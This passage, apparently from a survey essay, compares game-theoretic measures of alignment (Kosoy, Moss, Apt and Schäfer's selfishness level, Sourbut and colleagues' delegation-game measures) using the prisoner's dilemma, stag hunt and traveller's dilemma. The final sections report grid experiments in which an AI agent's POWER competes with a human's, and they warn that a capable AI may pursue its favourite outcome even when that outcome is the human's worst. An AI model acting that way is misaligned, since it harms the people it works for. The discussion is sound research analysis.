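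Rabin's restriction to efficient options removes the murder/suicide option from the calculation of the equitable payoff. But it also makes the measure depend on B's payoffs again, and B's help no longer counts as kind if it also benefits B. In the stag hunt, if B expects A to hunt stag, B's kindness is 0 for hunting stag and −1 for hunting hare. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger object to this. In their example, a firm that pays a high wage counts as kind if it thinks the worker has up to an even chance of responding with effort, but its kindness drops to zero if it thinks the chance is any higher. They prefer to exclude only options that are wasteful whatever the other player does, and they argue that friends who benefit from a friendship can still be kind. Their objection seems even stronger for a measure of alignment. Common-payoff games are supposed to be the clearest case of alignment, but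 a player in one can never score above 0 on Rabin's scale, because any help also benefits the helper.

### Moss's welfare coefficient

Jonas Moss proposed measuring how well the two players do together. Let T be the expected total payoff, L the lowest total in any outcome, and U the sum of the players' separate maximum payoffs. Moss's coefficient is

a = (T − L) / (U − L)

In the prisoner's dilemma, L is 2 and U is 6, so mutual cooperation scores (4 − 2)/4 = 1/2. The table compares Moss's coefficient with Kosoy's.

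| A's choice, B's choice | Kosoy, B with A | Kosoy, A with B | Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Cooperate, defect** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| **Defect, cooperate** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Defect, defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stag, stag** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Stag, hare** | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| **Hare, stag** | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| **Hare, hare** | undefined | undefined | 3/5 |

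Matching pennies always scores 0, because every outcome has the lowest total. So Moss's coefficient gives constant-sum games the lowest value without assuming anything about how people play. The exception is a game in which neither player's payoff ever varies. In that case U equals L, and Moss sets the coefficient to 1. A common-payoff game scores 1 if the players reach the best outcome, and less if they fail to coordinate.

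The coefficient is closely related to the coordination-alignment metric α from *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, Stavrianos and Turner's June 8 post. Let W be the highest total in any outcome, so that α = W − U. The highest value that Moss's coefficient can take in a game is (W − L)/(U − L). Subtracting this from 1 gives

1 − highest a = (U − W) / (U − L) = −α / (U − L)

For the prisoner's dilemma, this is 2/4 = 1/2. Moss's coefficient puts α on a fixed scale, so doubling everyone's payoffs no longer changes the result. The remaining shortfall, (W − T)/(U − L), comes from missing the best joint outcome. When both players defect, the total shortfall is 1, half from conflicting interests and half from poor coordination. When both hunt hare in the stag hunt, the shortfall is 2/5, all from poor coordination.

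Sourbut and colleagues use the same two benchmarks but average the payoffs instead of adding them. They call W the "maximal" welfare and U the "ideal" welfare. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars each get 6 for taking the motorway or 2 for taking the beach road, less a penalty if both choose the same route. The maximal welfare is 4, when they take different routes, and the ideal welfare is 6, because each car would get 6 if it had the motorway to itself. They also define a separate measure of collective alignment, based on how far each player's payoffs differ from the group's welfare. They prove that the gap between ideal and maximal welfare shrinks to zero as this alignment becomes perfect, if the size of the players' payoffs stays the same.

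Moss's coefficient fails Turner's condition on separate rescaling. If the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are 10 times as large, L is 3 and U is 33. Mutual cooperation then scores about 0.63, but the outcome where the row player defects and the column player cooperates scores 0.9. With one player's payoffs rescaled, matching pennies also no longer scores 0 in every cell. Any measure based on total payoffs requires a choice about how much one player's gain counts against another's loss. Sourbut and colleagues accept this for their collective measure, and require it to stay the same only under changes that preserve the group's ranking of outcomes.

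Forged Invariant objected that Moss's measure gives the pair a single score, even when one player always cooperates and the other always defects. Forged Invariant proposed a separate score for each player in the prisoner's dilemma, and these scores match the Kosoy coefficients in the table. Moss replied that mutual cooperation should not get the highest score, because alignment means serving your own interests and the other player's at once, and players who both cooperate serve only each other's. Replacing U with the best attainable total would give mutual cooperation a score of 1, but Moss pointed out that zero-sum games would then get the highest score too. Moss also accepted that Kosoy's measure is probably the right one if alignment means only altruism.

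### How much altruism would it take?

A commenter, Vitor, proposed measuring alignment by the sacrifices a player is willing to make. Vitor called a change of strategy "a-altruistic" if the other player gains at least a units for each unit the player who switches loses. A player is a-aligned if no change available to them would give the other player more than a units for each unit they lose. Vitor meant 0 to describe someone who helps only when they lose nothing by it, 1 someone who maximises the total, and infinity someone who cares only about the other player.

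The definition is backwards. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma could give the other player 2 by giving up 1 and chooses not to, which makes the defector 2-aligned, supposedly more devoted to the other player than someone who maximises the total. Vitor noticed that the signs were wrong but had no time to correct them. Taking the reciprocal would probably give the intended result, that a defector values the other player's payoff at no more than half their own. Vitor considers two players who both hunt hare perfectly aligned, because neither could help the other by switching alone, however altruistic they were.

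*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) had already developed a related idea for whole games. A game's selfishness level is the smallest fraction of the total payoff that, when added to each player's own payoff, makes an outcome with the highest total a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating against a cooperator gives 2 plus 4 times the fraction, and defecting gives 3 plus 3 times the fraction, so the selfishness level is 1. At that level, each player counts their own payoff twice and the other's once, which matches the threshold of one half in the corrected version of Vitor's measure. The stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium.

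Matching pennies has an infinite level. It has no equilibrium without randomisation, and adding a share of the total payoff to each player's payoff can't create one, because the total is always 0. But Apt and Schäfer note that a constant-sum game that does have such an equilibrium gets 0, the same as a common-payoff game. Every outcome of such a game has the highest possible total, so the players need no altruism to reach it.

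## Three disagreements behind the choice of measure

### What the payoffs stand for

Altruism is awkward to measure in game theory, because a payoff table is usually meant to include it already. Dagon and two other commenters on Turner's question, Ericf and gjm, held that payoffs are utilities, numbers that reflect everything a player cares about. A player who doesn't try to maximise them is playing a different game from the one in the table. gjm applied this to Turner's two hunting partners. If a partner knows that you will hunt stag and still prefers the hare, the two of you are not in a stag hunt, because in a stag hunt both players like catching the stag best. The partner has to know, because a hunter who thinks the chance that you will hunt stag is below three in four does better on average with the hare. A partner who lets you down may therefore only have underestimated that chance.

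Turner answered that a payoff describes how good an outcome is for a player, which doesn't imply that the player maximises it. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs satisfy certain inequalities, whatever the players do. He wanted to allow for players who always pick the same action, or who are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. He described each player by a response function, which assigns to every strategy profile the strategy that the player would choose in response, whether or not it is a best response.

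gjm looked up the usual meaning in several books. In *Two-Person Game Theory*, Anatol Rapoport notes that a man playing draughts with a child may prefer to lose, in which case losing must get the larger payoff. gjm admitted that Rapoport uses "payoff" both for prize money and for what the prize is worth to the player, but thought it clear from context that the theory concerns the latter. Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* equates payoffs with utilities outright. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats "payoffs" as game theory's word for the participants' value systems. In *Choice and Consequence* he allows two kinds of number, those that only rank the outcomes and those whose expected value the players try to maximise.

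This is good evidence about usage, which is all gjm claimed. Anyone may define payoffs differently, but then has to explain how they relate to what the players want. Turner was not fully consistent about whether payoffs are utilities. In one exchange he said he wasn't equating payoffs with utility in the technical sense. In another he said they were utilities, though players might not maximise them, and admitted that his terminology had been unclear. Dagon came to like Kosoy's answer on the grounds that its payoffs were clearly not utilities, but Turner pointed out that Kosoy had defined the measure in terms of utility.

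gjm saw three ways to read the question. If payoffs are utilities, the table contains all the information about alignment. If they are something like money, and the players care about nothing except who gets how much, the table contains none of it, and everything depends on how each player values the two sums. If the players meet repeatedly, someone has to specify how before anyone can measure anything. Turner thought the repeated game came closest to what he meant, but with response functions in place of actual repetition.

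The prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when the payoffs are money. Suppose they are dollars, and consider two attitudes that both players might have:

| Outcome | Dollars | Utility if both want the largest total | Utility if both want only to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, cooperate** | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Cooperate, defect** | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | −3, +3 |
| **Defect, cooperate** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | +3, −3 |
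| **Defect, defect** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

With the same dollar payoffs, one attitude produces a common-payoff game and the other a zero-sum game. But the table does contain some of the information, contrary to gjm's claim that it contains none. If each player values a dollar for the other player half as much as a dollar for themselves, the correlation between their utilities is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.8 in the stag hunt. The players have the same attitudes in both games, so the difference must come from the dollar amounts.

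The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned Turner about players who act against their own payoffs. Shah argued that an agent can make mistakes in getting what it wants, but if it does the exact opposite, the word "wants" no longer seems to mean anything. His example was a fixed-sum game in which B does whatever is best for A. He mentioned a possible compromise that allows agents to make mistakes, but not to choose as badly as possible. He was also drawn to a more radical view, that an abstract agent has no preferences beyond those its choices reveal, although people can also state theirs.

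Shah's objection seems right about the selfless player who loses at matching pennies on purpose. If B wants A to win, B's utility is A's payoff, and the correct table is a common-payoff game with a correlation of 1. Turner and his critics then agree that B is aligned, and disagree only about whether B was playing a zero-sum game. The dispute affects the score when B tries to win but plays badly. The utilities are still zero-sum, so a measure based on them gives the lowest value, while the Kosoy coefficient can be 1.

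### Whether alignment belongs to the game or to its play

When a commenter asked Turner to describe the property without the word "aligned", he gave two answers. One was how far a player's actions further the other's interests, which requires knowing how the players respond. The other was how far their interests coincide, which he thought was more like a correlation. The commenter had him rate this game:

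| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 0 | 5, 100 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |

Turner's first impression was that the game is perfectly aligned if both players make sensible choices. The row player always does better by choosing top, and the column player's best response is to choose right, which gives both the most they can get. But the correlation is about −0.005. When the column player chooses right, the row player has a Kosoy coefficient of 1, but only by luck. If all the column player's payoffs in the top row were 200 lower, the row player would still choose top, and the coefficient would be 0.

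gjm's objection to the Kosoy coefficient was that it rates a single act. An act can be favourable or unfavourable to someone, but agents and incentives are what can be aligned. When people call an AI system aligned, they mean that it tends to act in their interests over a wide range of situations. One could treat everything the system ever does as a single game, with its whole program as its strategy. But asking for a high coefficient would then amount to asking for the system's behaviour to turn out well, which people wanted anyway.

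As a possible repair, gjm suggested looking at the coefficient B gets by maximising B's own payoff, whatever A does. This measures B's incentives, but it amounts to assuming that B plays a best response, so the prisoner's dilemma again scores 0, the same as matching pennies. It would still score 0 if cooperating cost B a penny and earned A a fortune. Averaging over A's possible strategies helps in the stag hunt, where the result is 1/4 if every probability of A hunting stag is equally likely, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where B's best choice is always the same. These results support gjm's earlier remark that something more was needed to express how far incentives are misaligned.

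In their work on delegation games, Sourbut and colleagues separate the two ideas. They treat alignment as a feature of the game and capability as a feature of how the agents play it. Each person, or principal, has one agent, so there are four things to measure. Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, and collective alignment compares the preferences of all the players. Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own payoff, and collective capability is how well the agents overcome their conflicting incentives. The measures have to meet five requirements:

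- Any combination of alignment and capability must be possible.
- Alignment is perfect only if preferences are identical. Individual alignment is 0 only if they are opposite.
- Fully capable agents achieve the highest welfare available to them. If they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, the principals get their highest welfare too.
- Perfect collective alignment means that all players can have their best outcome at once.
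- Changes to the payoffs that leave the relevant preferences intact must not affect the scores.

The requirement about the principals' welfare needs an extra condition, because agents may share their principals' preferences exactly but give one principal's gains more weight than another's. They then reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without hurting another, but it may not have the highest total welfare.

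To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value, such as the average, from a player's payoffs and divide by their overall size. Write û for the result. In their experiments the size, m, is the square root of the sum of squares. Individual alignment between two sets of payoffs is then

1 − ½‖û₁ − û₂‖

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of the difference in the same way. Collective alignment is

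1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) ‖μ − ûᵢ‖

where μ is the sum of the centred payoffs divided by the sum of their sizes, and stands for the welfare of the group. Players with stronger preferences count for more.

When two players' payoffs vary equally, the individual and collective formulas give the same score, 1 − ½√(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between their payoffs. The score is 0 for matching pennies, about 0.05 for the prisoner's dilemma and about 0.29 for the stag hunt. The measure ranks such games in the same order as aphyer's suggestion. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 10 leaves the individual scores unchanged but raises collective alignment to about 0.69 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.67 in matching pennies. The group's welfare then consists mostly of the row player's payoffs, so the player with most of the weight is closely aligned with it.

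Sourbut and colleagues warn that measuring size by the largest deviation alone can give the lowest score to preferences that are not fully opposed. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, would score 0, the same as matching pennies, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Turner had complained that correlation gives equal weight to outcomes no sensible player would reach. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only equilibrium outcomes and decided against it. The equilibria depend on how capable the players are, so measured alignment would change with skill. They also argue that the result of a game doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree. They therefore give every outcome some weight, though not necessarily equal weight.

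Individual capability applies Kosoy's fraction to a player's own payoff. In Turner's example of two hunting partners, when you hunt stag and your partner hunts hare, your partner gets 3 but could have got 4, so their capability is 0. Turner considered this partner less aligned with you than one who hunts stag, but by this measure the partner is equally aligned and plays badly.

A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also has a capability of 0, because defecting would have given them a higher payoff. That sounds odd when both players cooperate and do well. Sourbut and colleagues account for cooperation with collective capability, and suggest observing the agents alone and together to distinguish individual from collective capability. They add that the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is defect. Agents with better ways to cooperate, such as binding commitments, would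 not be in one. This distinction works well if the payoffs are known and mean what gjm said they mean. It works badly for an observer who knows only the dollar amounts, because they would mistake generosity for incompetence.

### What the number should predict

Sourbut and colleagues want their measures to explain how well people fare. They average payoffs instead of adding them, so the gap between their ideal and maximal welfare is −α/n for n players, where α is Stavrianos and Turner's coordination-alignment metric. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gap is 1. They prove that the gap is at most K(Σmᵢ/n)(1 − collective alignment), where K depends on how one measures size and can be set to 1 if size is measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

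This bound is loose in the small games. It allows a gap of about 2.12 in both the prisoner's dilemma, where the true gap is 1, and the stag hunt, where it is 0. The bound is the same for both because it depends only on the difference between the players' payoffs in each cell, and those differences are identical in the two games. So a low collective alignment score doesn't rule out everyone having their favourite outcome, although a perfect score guarantees that they can.

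A second bound concerns how far the players fall short of maximal welfare. When all players act for themselves, with no principals involved, it reduces to

maximal welfare − actual welfare ≤ (w₀ − wε) + (1 − C)(maximal welfare − w₀)

Here w₀ is the lowest average welfare in any Nash equilibrium, wε is the lowest average welfare when players make mistakes as large as their capabilities allow, and C is the players' collective capability. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who make no mistakes lose at most 1 − C. If the players are agents acting for principals, the bound has another term for agents whose preferences differ from their principals', and a remainder for agents who weigh the principals' interests wrongly.

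To test the bounds, Sourbut and colleagues varied one of the four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment had a larger effect than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Games with up to about 1,000 outcomes showed the same overall pattern with looser bounds. The result for collective capability is less informative than it looks, because they averaged over outcomes whose welfare lay above a minimum, and higher collective capability raises that minimum, which made a rise in the average likely from the start.

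Their most useful result for choosing a measure may be that high collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In a family of games called the traveller's dilemma, collective alignment approaches 1 as the number of options grows, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the available welfare. In a common version, two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the traveller with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2, and the other receives the lower claim minus 2. Both would do well by claiming 100, but each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

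The correlation between the travellers' payoffs is about 0.99, and their collective alignment is about 0.92. α is −2, as in the prisoner's dilemma, although the stakes are far larger. At the equilibrium, each traveller has a Kosoy coefficient of 0, because a higher claim would have given the other traveller 4 instead of 2. The high correlation correctly indicates that the travellers mostly want the same outcomes, but predicting what they will get also requires knowing how they play.

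Stavrianos and Turner wanted instead to predict when one player's POWER comes at another's expense. The closest thing to a test is the experiments that Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) reported in *Instrumental convergence* and the preceding post in the same series. In the preceding post, they placed two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI, on a three-by-three grid. The agents could share a cell and could not block each other, but each one's reward depended on where both of them stood. The rewards for each of the 81 joint positions were random numbers between 0 and 1.

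The human agent first learned its best policy while the AI agent moved at random. The experimenters then froze the human's policy and let the AI agent learn its best policy against it, to represent an AI that learns much faster than people. They repeated this for many pairs of goals, calculated both agents' POWER in each position, and compared the correlation between the agents' rewards with the correlation between their POWER across positions.

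With identical rewards, both correlations were 1. The human agent had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. With unrelated rewards, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The experimenters then used identical rewards some of the time and unrelated ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached 0 only when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2.

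This supports the idea that agents can compete for power without having opposed goals, but the figure of 0.2 applies to one tiny world and depends on how the experimenters mixed the rewards. They define POWER differently from the constant-sum theorem. Their human agent cannot adapt to the AI, so its POWER is what an outdated policy achieves, not the payoff from a best response. Some of the conflict may come from this inability to adapt. The experimenters also warn that reward correlation is unsuitable for measuring alignment in real applications. Even when the correlation is high overall, the AI's favourite outcome may be the human's worst, and a capable AI would pursue it.

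Turner later added a more basic caution to his website's copy of Stavrianos's POWER post. The post treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which Turner now calls a misconception. He argues that rewards in AI training often act less like incentives than like a learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly each example changes the system. This matters for anyone who fills in a payoff table with the rewards used to train real systems. For example, Urgun and Gungor's correlation between the cooking agents' extra rewards describes the signals that shaped the agents, but the agents may have learned to pursue other goals. The caution doesn't affect the theorem, which takes the players' payoffs as given, or the grid experiments, which define the agents' policies as the best ones for their rewards.
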